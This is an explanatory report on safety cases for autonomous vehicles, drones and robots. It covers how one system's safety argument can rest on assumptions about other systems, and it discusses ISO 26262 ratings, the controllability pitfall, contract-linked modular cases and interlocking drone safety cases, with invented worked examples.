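# Safety cases for autonomous systems that share the world with other systems

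## What a safety case is and how one system's case depends on others

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The people who build or run the system write it, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may operate. Definitions vary little between fields. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, uses almost the same wording as the definition above, and ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

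Both definitions tie safety to a particular environment. That condition is fairly easy to meet for a steam boiler, but much harder for an autonomous system (a driverless car, a drone or a software agent that acts without a person directing each step), because an autonomous system's environment contains people and machines that react to it. Some of those machines have their own safety cases.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

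*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) defines the basic terms. A claim is an assertion about some property of the system. Evidence is the factual material that supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. A subclaim is a claim that supports a larger claim. An assumption is a claim made without justification.

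Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through the example of a pump that gives insulin to patients. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins begins by pinning down the words: a design document fixes which pump the claim covers, the user's guide fixes what counts as routine, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every hazard as low as is reasonably practicable. The argument then goes hazard by hazard. The log of known hazards has three entries (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), so three subclaims sit under the top claim. One of them might continue like this, with invented details:

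- Claim: the pump will not push a patient's blood sugar below the safe minimum.
- Argument: the pump could do this only by delivering too much insulin, and a limiter caps the dose.
- Evidence: in bench tests the limiter held every time.
- Assumption: the clinician entered the right dose.
- Defeater: the testers used new pumps, and a worn valve might leak.

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim. The writers must either answer it or accept it as remaining doubt. The worn valve only weakens the support for the claim, which could still be true. A hospital record of a pump overdosing a patient would be a stronger kind of defeater because it is evidence that the claim is false.

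Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, stresses that safety cases are inductive arguments rather than proofs. Good evidence makes the conclusion likely but does not guarantee it, and engineers have no agreed method for measuring how likely it is. Rushby also shows how much an argument can depend on an assumption. Suppose engineers argue that an aircraft component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. This argument assumes that no other mode exists. If one does, the component can be dangerous even if all three subclaims are true.

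### Where the practice came from

Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters. By Rushby's account, British nuclear engineers began using them for reactor design after the 1957 Windscale accident, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community began to require "safety reports" from hazardous plants. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Within a decade, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%, though other reforms and better equipment must account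 for some of the fall.

Hawkins lists rail, automotive, nuclear, air, medical, oil and gas, and defence as industries that now use safety cases. Their legal force differs by industry. Nuclear and offshore operators in Britain must have one, and by 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration required one from companies seeking clearance for infusion pumps. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), international regulation for automated vehicles makes a safety argument a condition of type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before sale.

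A safety case can be legally required and still be poor. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Hawkins recounts that the actual one missed the key dangers and had become a paperwork exercise. Hawkins and other critics attribute such failures to confirmation bias, in which engineers start out believing the system is safe and collect evidence to match.

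The accidents at Flixborough, Seveso and Piper Alpha all happened in process industries, and Rushby notes that experience in those industries shaped the idea of a safety case. A chemical plant is fenced, and its operator controls most of what could invalidate its safety argument, including who comes in and what they are trained to do, whereas a driverless taxi company controls very little on the street besides its own cars.

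### Drawing a boundary on paper

Automated vehicles can't be fenced off from other traffic, so their developers specify the conditions in which they are designed to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of carmakers, suppliers, engineering consultancies and academics, quotes the usual industry wording, which covers geography, time of day and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". If a developer excludes snow, motorways and every street beyond the city centre, the safety case needs to cover only the remaining conditions.

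When an automated vehicle cannot safely continue, because it has reached the edge of those conditions or a sensor has failed, it enters a minimal risk condition, which is often a stop. A stationary car does not run anyone over, so a well-executed stop counts as a success in the vehicle's own safety case.

The operational design domain lists the conditions a vehicle requires in its surroundings. It need not cover what the people and systems around it require of the vehicle, and other road users have no obligation to read it.

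### Systems of systems

A system of systems is a set of interacting systems that different parties own, run and change independently. The standard reference, *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998), proposes two tests for identifying one.

Operational independence means that each component could do useful work by itself if someone took the whole apart. Managerial independence means that the components actually do operate independently, with separate organisations acquiring them and continuing to run them for their own purposes. A missile fails both tests because its motor and sensor are of no use alone. An air defence network passes if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate separately. SEBoK's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, credits Maier with five criteria, but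 Maier's paper applies only these two.

Maier distinguishes a system of systems from an ordinary system by who can tell whom what to do, and explicitly rejects size, complexity and geographic spread as tests. An air defence network with one owner and one commander is an ordinary system even if it covers hundreds of square miles, while a collection of independently commanded weapons on a single ship is a system of systems. Maier also classifies systems of systems by authority. In a directed one, a central manager runs the whole for a purpose. In a collaborative one, such as the Internet, a central body exists but cannot compel anybody. A virtual one has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose, and Maier's example is a national economy.

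Road transport falls near the loose end of this range. Maier classed the intelligent transport systems then under discussion as between collaborative and virtual, because nobody controlled their standards and governments, firms and travellers would often have conflicting aims. The danger is that designers overestimate their control. A central manager can order a component to act against its own interest for the good of the whole, but without such a manager, the component's owner is unlikely to agree to this.

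A taxi fleet and a fire service pass both of Maier's tests because each would keep working without the other and each has its own managers and budget. They are constituent systems, the independently run members of a larger system of systems that includes the streets, the traffic lights and other drivers. Nobody designed that larger system or signs off a safety case for it.

### Three ways a sound case can fail

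In this report, a safety case is sound if its reasoning is valid and its evidence and assumptions were true when the assessor approved it. A sound case can still fail later, even if the system does exactly what its designers intended.

Other actors may adapt to the system. If drivers learn that driverless cars always brake for them, some will cut in more sharply, and traffic on the road will no longer match the traffic in the developers' tests. This is called ecosystem adaptation. The ecosystem is everything outside the system's boundary that affects the system's safety or that the system affects: people, other machines, infrastructure, rules and attackers.

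The environment may also change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as roadworks, wetter weather or a new traffic code. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) states that assurance is "not once and for all", because an argument is useful only in the context its writers intended it for. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, want the case for an autonomous vehicle to cover whether the vehicle is fit to deploy initially and whether it will stay trustworthy as its surroundings and the threats to it change.

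Finally, the system's behaviour may break an assumption in someone else's safety case. This failure is the easiest to miss, because every claim in the system's own case can remain true. MISRA treats a car journey as a service with three contributors: the vehicle, the people in it, and the road network with its supporting services. Each can have its own claim that it has taken all appropriate measures against harm. MISRA points out that all three claims can be true while the claim about the whole service is false. One party may have made a wrong assumption about another's work, or the combination may produce an emergent hazard, a danger that arises from how systems interact and that nobody sees by studying each of them alone.

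No organisation is responsible for checking those assumptions against one another, and according to MISRA nobody knows how much anyone does this in practice. The white paper recommends that each organisation at least write down the significant assumptions it makes about the others. It says the organisations would probably not consider formal service-level contracts worth the effort.

Current standards do little to help. Roger Rivett, quoted in the University of York's *Beyond vehicle safety*, observes that they require an argument only for the particular development in hand, and he wants the scope widened to the whole vehicle and all its interactions. Many of the assumptions are also unwritten. *The Bigger Picture of Safety on Roads* (Monkhouse, Rivett and Blackburn, 2025) describes road safety as resting on an argument that is effectively undocumented. That argument developed around human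 drivers, and driverless vehicles change it without anyone having to revise a document.

One event can involve more than one of these failures, but they are worth distinguishing because the evidence for them is in different places. The vehicle operator's own logs will probably include evidence of drivers cutting in or rain obscuring a sensor's view, but evidence of a broken assumption in another organisation's safety case is in that organisation's records, if it keeps any.

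### An invented example: driverless taxis and a fire service

Real robotaxis have got in the way of emergency crews, but the city and the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

A company runs driverless taxis. Its safety case includes the claim that a taxi which cannot continue will stop safely. The argument is that the car brakes gently, switches on its hazard lights and stands still until it can move again or help arrives. The evidence is a large set of tests and road logs. On average each taxi makes one unplanned stop per 2,000 hours of operation, and the stop lasts 10 minutes. In its safety case, the company counts all these stops as safe.

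The city's fire service claims that its engines reach fires in time. It argues from where its stations are and how long the drives take, and its evidence is years of recorded journeys. The argument depends on clear streets, or at least on drivers pulling over when they hear a siren, though perhaps nobody has ever written that assumption down.

Take one fire engine's route, and suppose it covers 3% of the places where taxis make their unplanned stops. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so each taxi spends 1/6 ÷ 2,000 of its time stopped, or one part in 12,000. For a fleet of N taxis on the road, the expected number standing on the route at any moment is

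N × (1/12,000) × 0.03 = N/400,000.

| Situation | Taxis stopped anywhere in the city | Expected on the engine's route |
|---|---|---|
| 200 taxis, ordinary day | about 0.017 | 0.0005 |
| 4,000 taxis, ordinary day | about 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 taxis, power cut stops 10% at once | 400 | 12 |

When the expected number of stopped taxis is this small, it is nearly the same as the chance of finding at least one. With 200 taxis, the engine would find one on about one run in 2,000, which the fire service would be right to ignore. With 4,000 taxis, it would find one on about one run in 100. That is a nuisance but perhaps tolerable, since delivery vans and ordinary breakdowns block streets too.

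Each taxi stops once per 2,000 hours in both rows, so a safety case built on the rate per vehicle would pass at either fleet size. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) argue that when a vehicle is to become a key part of a city's transport, the scale of deployment brings stricter requirements, and that developers should build those into their early trials.

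The power cut stops 400 taxis at once, perhaps because the traffic lights have gone dark. About 12 of them stand on the route, which is 1,200 times the ordinary figure for the same fleet. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats stops as unconnected events scattered through the year, and here they have a common cause. If each stopped taxi has an independent 3% chance of being on the route, the chance that the route is clear is 0.97^400, or about 5 in a million. The 10-minute average may not hold either, because the power could stay off for hours.

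The company's fleet of 4,000 taxis, running around the clock, makes about 17,500 unplanned stops a year. The power cut adds 400, an increase of a little over 2%, so an assessor who checked the yearly stop rate against the safety case would find little wrong.

All three kinds of failure can appear in this city. The power cut is a change in the environment that the taxis did not cause. If other drivers adapt by learning to cut in front of the taxis, and this doubles the rate of unplanned stops, the ordinary figure for 4,000 taxis rises from 0.01 to 0.02. When taxis stop on the route for any reason, they break an assumption in the fire service's safety case, but the company still records safe stops.

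Neither organisation could have worked out the table alone, because only the company knows how many taxis it has and how often and where they stop, and only the fire service knows which streets its engines use. The 3% comes from comparing a map of the taxis' stops with a map of the engines' routes, and neither safety case gives anybody a reason to do that.

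## The first view: assure one system within stated limits

On the first view, a safety case should cover a single product. Its writers state the conditions in which the product will operate and what they assume about everything else, then argue as thoroughly as they can that it is safe within those limits. The taxi company has no reason to compare its map with the fire service's, and on this view it doesn't need to. The main standards for automated vehicles take this approach.

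### Why keep the case narrow

The best reason to assure one system at a time is that each system has an owner who can change it. If an assessor finds a flaw in the safety argument for a car, the company that designed the car can redesign it, and the assessor can withhold approval until it does. A street has no such owner, so even an excellent safety case for the whole street could identify problems that nobody has the power to fix.

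Narrowing the case also lets engineers finish it. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start from every scenario that could occur in the real world and use the stated limits to reduce that set. Some scenarios within the limits will be ones nobody has thought of, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list them all for an urban street. The engineers' job is to make the unidentified part as small as possible, and without limits they could hardly tell whether it was shrinking.

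Evidence about a single system can also be gathered before launch. A developer can brake a car on wet asphalt a thousand times in testing, but it can observe how a city reacts to 4,000 driverless taxis only after the city has them.

Developers who state limits are still responsible for what happens beyond them. Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim of the safety case into two claims, that the system is safe within its stated context and that it remains sufficiently safe when it leaves that context. To support the second claim, developers must show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for keeping risk low outside it.

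### How the outside world gets into the case

The York guidance, now at version 1.1, describes the procedure in the most detail. Developers first write down what the system will do by itself and what it leaves to people. A robot that delivers packages around an office, for example, may rely on a person to load it safely. Next they describe the surroundings in an operational domain model, which extends the operational design domain to any kind of autonomous system. The level of detail matters. A model that lists only "doors" leaves out translucent ones, which a laser sensor may not detect, and a model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children separately from adults. Too much detail, however, produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

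The developers then write operating scenarios, and people with varied experience review them. Simulations and field data help show what the reviewers missed. Under the guidance, developers should also consider "non-mission interactions", meaning encounters with things that have no part in the system's task, such as when a driverless taxi meets a fire engine.

For each decision the system must make, the analysts draw up a table of what is really there, what the system believes is there, and what it could do. In the guidance's example, a robot meets an object in its path. If the robot fails to notice the object and carries on, it collides with it. Even if the robot notices the object and stops, the table records a possible obstruction hazard. A method designed for one system can therefore flag the stopped taxi from the invented city, although the table has no column for who needs the space.

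The safety requirements also rely on assumptions about other road users. In one of the guidance's examples, a car must keep far enough back to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The distance depends on assumed braking performance and road friction, and the developers must validate and document those assumptions.

Some invented numbers show how much can rest on them. Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The automated car takes half a second to react and then slows at 6 m/s², while the developers assume that the vehicle ahead can slow at no more than 8 m/s². A vehicle braking from speed v at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the required gap is

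(20 × 0.5) + 20²/(2 × 6) − 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 33.3 − 25 ≈ 18 metres.

If the vehicle ahead has better brakes and slows at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The automated car then has 5 metres too little room to stop and hits it at about 28 km/h, even though it met its requirement.

Two international standards cover hazards from the car itself. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the designers specified the wrong behaviour or the sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera with no fault may still fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

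*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes a triggering condition as an operational situation in which an algorithm fails to reduce a hazard as intended. To find triggering conditions, developers must study the world outside the car, though they study it for its effects on the car.

The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be managing. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The scope of the second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles* includes both provisions, but that edition was still a working draft in July 2026, so the 2022 edition remains current. A motorist who has learned to cut in front of driverless taxis fits neither category well, because that motorist isn't using the taxi. The developers can still treat the behaviour as a triggering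 condition if they know about it.

UL 4600, an American standard, addresses the risk that developers will overlook something. Philip Koopman, the engineer who worked with Underwriters Laboratories on the standard, describes it as a collection of requirements and lessons learned. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from claims and supplies long lists of prompts. Wagner and Carlan, whose company helped to write the standard, sum up the prompts as "Have you considered this?" The prompts are a sensible defence against the confirmation bias that critics of safety cases complain about, because a writer who has to answer an awkward prompt can't leave the subject out.

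The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, alone or in a team such as a platoon. It also takes account of people who maintain the vehicle or interact with it without operating it. It probably goes further than the other documents described here in extending the safety case for one product to the people and vehicles around it.

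### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) is the second and current edition of ISO 26262. A third edition is in preparation, and its draft Part 8 went to a twelve-week ballot in October 2026. The standard's central procedure assigns each hazard a letter, called an automotive safety integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the parts that could cause it. The levels range from A, the least rigorous, to D, the most. Below A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary quality control is enough.

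NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a full worked example in August 2018, using the standard's first edition. The subject was automated lane centring, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. The analysts began by listing driving situations. They combined speed, type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present, and arrived at 48 situations. For each hazard in each situation they then:

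1. judged how often a car is in that situation (exposure);
2. imagined the crash that the hazard would cause there;
3. judged how badly that crash would hurt people (severity);
4. judged whether the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time (controllability);
5. looked up the letter that goes with the three judgements.

A hazard keeps the worst letter it receives in any situation. The classes are as follows.

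| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

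Adding the three class numbers reproduces all 36 cells of the lookup table, which covers classes 1 and above. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

A hazard that could kill people can still be rated QM if the situation is rare enough and people can easily avoid the harm. NHTSA stresses that a low rating does not make such a hazard any less severe. Each class of controllability that the analysts credit to the people involved lowers the rating by one letter, unless it is already QM. The definition of those people includes anyone near the car as well as those in it.

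### The same hazard with and without a driver

One of the hazards in NHTSA's study is that the lane-centring system steers too little and the car drifts off the road. The analysts considered a car that is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, with no pedestrians nearby, and hits a rigid obstacle beside the road. People could die, so severity is rated 3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in these driving conditions, so exposure is rated 4.

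If the driver is not paying attention, controllability is 3, and the total of 10 gives a rating of D. If the driver is attentive, NHTSA rates the hazard as a whole B. A hazard's overall rating is the worst rating among its situations, so this situation can be no worse than B. If severity and exposure stay the same, controllability can then be no worse than 1.

| | Attentive driver | No attentive driver |
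|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 3 |
| Exposure | 4 | 4 |
| Controllability | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |
| Rating | B | D |

The attentive driver is worth two letters. The road, the obstacle and the steering system are the same in both columns.

NHTSA cites research in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and other studies in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. A car at 110 km/h travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 300 metres in 10 seconds. For cars that need no driver, the analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to judge controllability, so they assumed the worst controllability class throughout.

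Some hazards get the same rating with or without a driver. When the system steers too much and pushes the car out of its lane, NHTSA rates the hazard D at every level of automation. A hazard gets a D only if it scores the maximum on all three scales, so the analysts did not lower this rating even when an attentive driver was present.

### The controllability pitfall

In the lane-centring study, one team of analysts could see both columns. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a case where nobody can. A carmaker rates its brakes, steering and lights on the assumption that a competent driver will cope if they fail. Another company then buys the car and fits equipment that drives it. The ratings stay in the carmaker's files, but the driver they assumed is no longer there, so the new equipment has to do everything the carmaker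 expected of the driver.

These expectations can be surprisingly broad. Koopman and colleagues have come across safety arguments, and sometimes real incidents, that relied on a person to press the brake pedal very hard after the power assistance failed, to keep control after a tyre burst, or to reach the roadside by starlight after the headlights went out. A developer of driving software might easily omit this last case from its requirements.

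The letter is not very informative by itself. For example, in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) give the sudden loss of power steering assistance a B rating in an ordinary car, where the driver can still turn the wheel by force. They also found that safety arguments for steering and brakes often treat an immediate return to manual control as a safe state, though it may not be one at higher levels of automation.

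Suppose the second company knows only that the carmaker's rating was B. Several combinations add up to 8:

- Severity 3, exposure 4, controllability 1. Without a driver the total is 10, and the rating becomes D.
- Severity 3, exposure 3, controllability 2. Without a driver the total is 9, and the rating becomes C.
- Severity 3, exposure 2, controllability 3. The driver never counted for anything, and the rating stays at B.

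The company can't tell which of these it has bought without seeing the analysis behind the letter. Koopman and colleagues therefore want developers to obtain or reconstruct every controllability assumption, and then show that the automated driver can do what the human was supposed to do. Developers who can't do both would need a different safety argument.

If the carmaker won't share its analysis, Koopman and colleagues also recommend that developers work through the possible failures of each vehicle component themselves and treat any defect reported in comparable production cars as something that could happen in theirs. Reported defects include acceleration without a command and drivetrain signals that gave the opposite of the actual direction of travel. These steps help, but engineers who reconstruct someone else's assumptions can't be certain they have found them all.

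### What a list of assumptions leaves out

Stating an assumption does not ensure that others will keep to it. A controllability class is about as explicit as an assumption can be, because the carmaker's engineers chose it from a published scale and recorded it. The company that removed the driver could still violate that assumption without ever seeing it. The problem is worse on the open road, where the automated car's developers have no dealings with whoever designs the brakes of the vehicle ahead.

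Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that a car with a driving system bolted on is a new product with a new owner, who should have redone the analysis. ISO 26262 provides for altering existing systems and for integrating systems that other people developed. On this reading, the pitfall is a failure to apply the first view properly. If developers doubt an assumption about other people, they can also stop relying on it, as NHTSA's analysts did when they assumed the worst class of controllability. The automated car in the braking example could keep a gap of 24 metres. Such precautions cost money or take up road space, but they don't require anyone else's cooperation.

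The answer works for assumptions that a developer makes about others, but does much less for assumptions that others make about the developer's product. The taxi company could remove every doubtful assumption from its own safety case and its taxis could still block the fire engine, because the assumption at risk is the fire service's.

The standards only partly help the company. ISO 26262 does not cover how a system performs when it is working normally, which includes a taxi stopping as designed. Engineers could still use the standard's exposure scale, but it measures how much time one vehicle spends in a given situation, so, like the stop rate per taxi, it would not reflect the growth of the fleet.

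ISO 21448 looks more promising, since a company could treat "stops in front of fire engines" as a flaw in the specified behaviour. York's obstruction hazard and a well-chosen prompt from UL 4600 could also help the company find this flaw. A defender can fairly argue that a company which overlooks fire engines has written a poor safety case, and that one meeting with the fire service would have fixed it. After launch, safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims still hold, might also expose the problem.

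But the company has to think of the fire service before it can arrange the meeting, and it has to do the same for ambulances, tram operators, road repair crews and other companies' driverless cars. It also needs the fire service's map of engine routes, which the fire service can refuse to share unless the law requires it to. York's guidance covers one autonomous system before deployment, including its interactions with other systems, but not the additional problems that arise when several systems collaborate.

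### Do safety cases work at all?

The first view assumes that writing a safety case makes a product safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research that tested this assumption, found very little, and called the empirical evidence "weak". All three helped to write the York guidance, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the method.

The main study they found, done for NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They judged accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes. The fall in British offshore accidents after the Piper Alpha disaster does not show the effect of safety cases alone either, because they were only one of the changes made.

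Some engineers argue that detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry would be a better use of effort than safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a prominent safety researcher, has suggested that safety cases may do harm, even ignoring their cost. Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticisms, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

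Supporters of safety cases mainly respond that the same doubt applies to most safety work, because serious accidents are rare, companies guard their data, and no manager will pay to develop a product twice so that researchers can compare the results. They therefore think the useful question is whether and when safety cases do better than the alternatives. That is reasonable, but it leaves them with plausible arguments and not much data.

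Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a log showing that every known risk is tolerable, and the documents that the airborne software standard requires. Researchers would ask whether each method improved engineers' understanding of how software failures lead to accidents, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years.

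Habli and colleagues offer two plausible hypotheses. The first is that a more rigorous argument would make almost no difference for conventional wheel-braking software on a piloted aircraft. The second is that it would reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself, although too much formal notation might hide the uncertainties that matter. If both are right, safety cases would be most useful for the kind of system this view sets out to assure. Habli and colleagues expect a study testing these hypotheses to be expensive, and they are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

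## The second view: link safety cases by explicit contracts

On the second view, every safety case should come with a safety contract, which lists what the organisation guarantees to others and what it needs from them. Each organisation still writes a case for its own system, but anyone can then compare two contracts to check whether one system supplies what the other requires. If the taxi company and the fire service had published such contracts, they could have found the conflict between them by comparing the documents.

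### Safety cases in modules

Linking safety cases by contracts began as a way to manage large documents. Separate teams write the safety cases for a military aircraft's navigation, engine control and flight control, and someone has to combine them. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly borrows a method from software engineering. Programmers record what each component provides and requires so that they can change its internals without changing the other components.

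Kelly divides a safety case into modules and gives each one an interface, which lists the claims the module supports, the evidence it presents, the context it assumes and what it takes from other modules. Two modules fit together if one supports a claim the other needs and their evidence and context are consistent. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, a software team might show that a braking program responds in time on dry runways, while the aircraft team needs the same claim for all runways. The wording of the two claims could match even though the modules don't fit. When modules do fit, the engineers record the match as a contract. A team can then change its design without disturbing the others, as long as it keeps its guarantees.

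Britain's railways had a similar arrangement between separate companies. Regulations made in 2000 required the infrastructure controller, the train operators and the station operators each to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive. Train operators inevitably made assumptions about the track, and station operators about the trains. The overall case for train travel was only implicit in these separate documents. A European standard for railway signalling went a little further by reserving one of the six parts of a safety case for links to related cases.

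Kelly also lists the dangers of dividing up a case. The most serious is that each team assumes another team is dealing with a hazard, so nobody does. Kelly writes that safety is not a "sum of parts" property, and at least one module has to cover the interactions between the others. An aircraft manufacturer can give that job to an employee. ASCOS, a European aviation safety project, proposes an "argument architect" to help manage the modules and contracts across the whole aviation system, but a city's streets have nobody in that position.

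### The rule for two systems

Call the first system's assumption A₁ and its guarantee G₁, and the second system's A₂ and G₂. Let E stand for the facts about the environment they share. Each owner's safety case has to establish one statement:

- if A₁ holds, then G₁ holds;
- if A₂ holds, then G₂ holds.

The contract check adds two more:

- E and G₁ together imply A₂;
- E and G₂ together imply A₁.

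If the first system needs nothing from the second, A₁ follows from E alone. A₁ then implies G₁, G₁ implies A₂, and A₂ implies G₂. If each system relies on the other, the argument is circular, because G₂ is also needed to establish A₁. The four statements then either all hold or all fail, and the argument doesn't rule out that they all fail.

Suppose two delivery robots share a corridor, and each must keep to its own half. Each robot's maker has shown that it stays in its half as long as the other robot does the same. Both safety cases are correct and the contract check passes, but the robots can still both be in the wrong half, because then both assumptions are false and neither guarantee applies.

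The makers can repair the argument by bringing in time. Each maker shows that if the other robot has kept to its half up to now, its own robot will keep to its half for the next tenth of a second. They also show that both robots start in the right place. It follows by induction that neither robot ever leaves its half, because the first to do so would have to leave while the other had kept to its half up to that moment, and the makers have ruled that out. E also has to hold throughout.

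The repair works only if each guarantee depends on what the other robot did earlier, not on what it is doing at the same instant. It also doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each robot guarantees that it will go through a doorway after the other has, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

### A contract for the taxis and the fire service

In the invented city, the taxi company guarantees only that its taxis will stop safely, while the fire service assumes that routes will be clear. The guarantee doesn't imply the assumption, so the check fails before the company puts any taxis on the road.

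To write a contract that could pass, the fire service would have to replace "clear" with a number. If it can tolerate a stopped taxi on the route in one run out of 1,000, the company could run 400 taxis, because the expected number of stopped taxis on the route was N/400,000 for a fleet of N. To run 4,000, the company would have to cut the average time a taxi stands on the route from ten minutes to one. Staff might do this by moving stopped taxis remotely, but they would need a map of the fire service's routes and an alert when an engine sets out.

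Each organisation now relies on the other, but the dependency is not circular, because the fire service's control room can send the map and the alert whether or not the streets are clear. The contract also accounts for the fleet's growth.

The two organisations must still write down E, which includes a working mobile network and the less obvious condition that taxis stop independently of one another. In the power cut, 400 taxis stop at once, so E no longer holds and the contract guarantees nothing. Staff who could move one taxi in a minute now have 400 to move, if they can reach them at all, because the network may fail too.

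*Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts* (Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser) handles this kind of failure with two levels of contract. A strong contract must hold wherever the system operates. A weak contract offers more, but only while some extra assumptions hold. The taxi company could make the one-minute promise a weak contract. Under a strong contract, it could promise to tell the fire service which streets its taxis are blocking, using their last known positions if necessary.

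Sljivo and colleagues' own example is a platoon, a line of cars that drive close together and warn one another of braking by radio. If the radio fails, each car relies on its distance sensor and leaves a larger gap. If the distance sensor also fails, the car asks its driver to take over, and it slows to a standstill if the driver doesn't respond in time. Each of these modes of operation has its own contract.

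Moving from one mode to the next takes time. A car that needs to widen its gap from 10 to 30 metres, and drops back at 2 metres per second, spends ten seconds too close to the car in front. Sljivo and colleagues want engineers to estimate how often this happens and how long it lasts, because a crash could occur in those seconds even if every mode is safe once the car has fully switched to it. Their case study used one-eighth-scale model cars.

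### Interlocking cases for drones

*Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Urban Environments* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2018) places the contract between each drone and the airspace it would enter. Small drones deliver goods, shoot video and search for missing people in the same crowded airspace, and a failure could kill someone or damage property. Engineers have used mathematical proof to check large military drones, but an airspace operator can't realistically demand it from every maker of small ones. Some people who write drone software have no safety training.

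The airspace operator therefore writes the more rigorous safety case, covering the infrastructure that manages the airspace. Wherever that case depends on what a drone does, its writers mark the assumption as an interlock point. Each drone's developer then writes a smaller, partial case with a claim to match each of these points. There are three kinds:

| Tag | When the operator checks it | What the drone's developer supplies |
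|---|---|---|
| @entry | Once, as the drone arrives | A claim that the drone meets the constraint, with evidence |
| @monitor | Continuously or on demand during the flight | A claim that the drone meets the constraint, with evidence |
| @usac | Not fully checkable by measurement | A complete argument, delivered before entry |

A minimum battery charge could be an @entry constraint, and regular position reports could be an @monitor constraint. Avoiding collisions might need the @usac tag, because one drone could use cameras while another uses radio signals, and no single measurement would suit both.

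The operator keeps a reputation score for each drone, based on how well it meets expectations in flight. If a drone fails to report its position consistently, its score falls. The operator can then increase the minimum distance between it and other drones, order it to leave, or refuse it entry in future. Increasing the distance is probably the most useful at short notice, because the operator can move the other drones without relying on the unreliable one.

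These responses depend on monitoring, which helps least with the assumptions tagged @usac, the hardest to measure. The 2018 system does not analyse those arguments while the drone is flying, so for these assumptions the contract mostly helps to settle responsibility afterwards. The system keeps the developer's full case so that investigators can examine it after an accident or malfunction and hold the drone's operator to account.

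Vierhauser and colleagues tested the approach by writing an infrastructure case and representative drone cases for two emergency-response projects. They ran detailed simulations on Dronology, their own system for controlling drones, and flew real drones outdoors to evaluate the monitoring and reputation scores. *Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Shared Airspaces* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2021), the fuller journal version, concludes that interlocking cases "can be effective" for identifying, specifying and monitoring constraints on drones.

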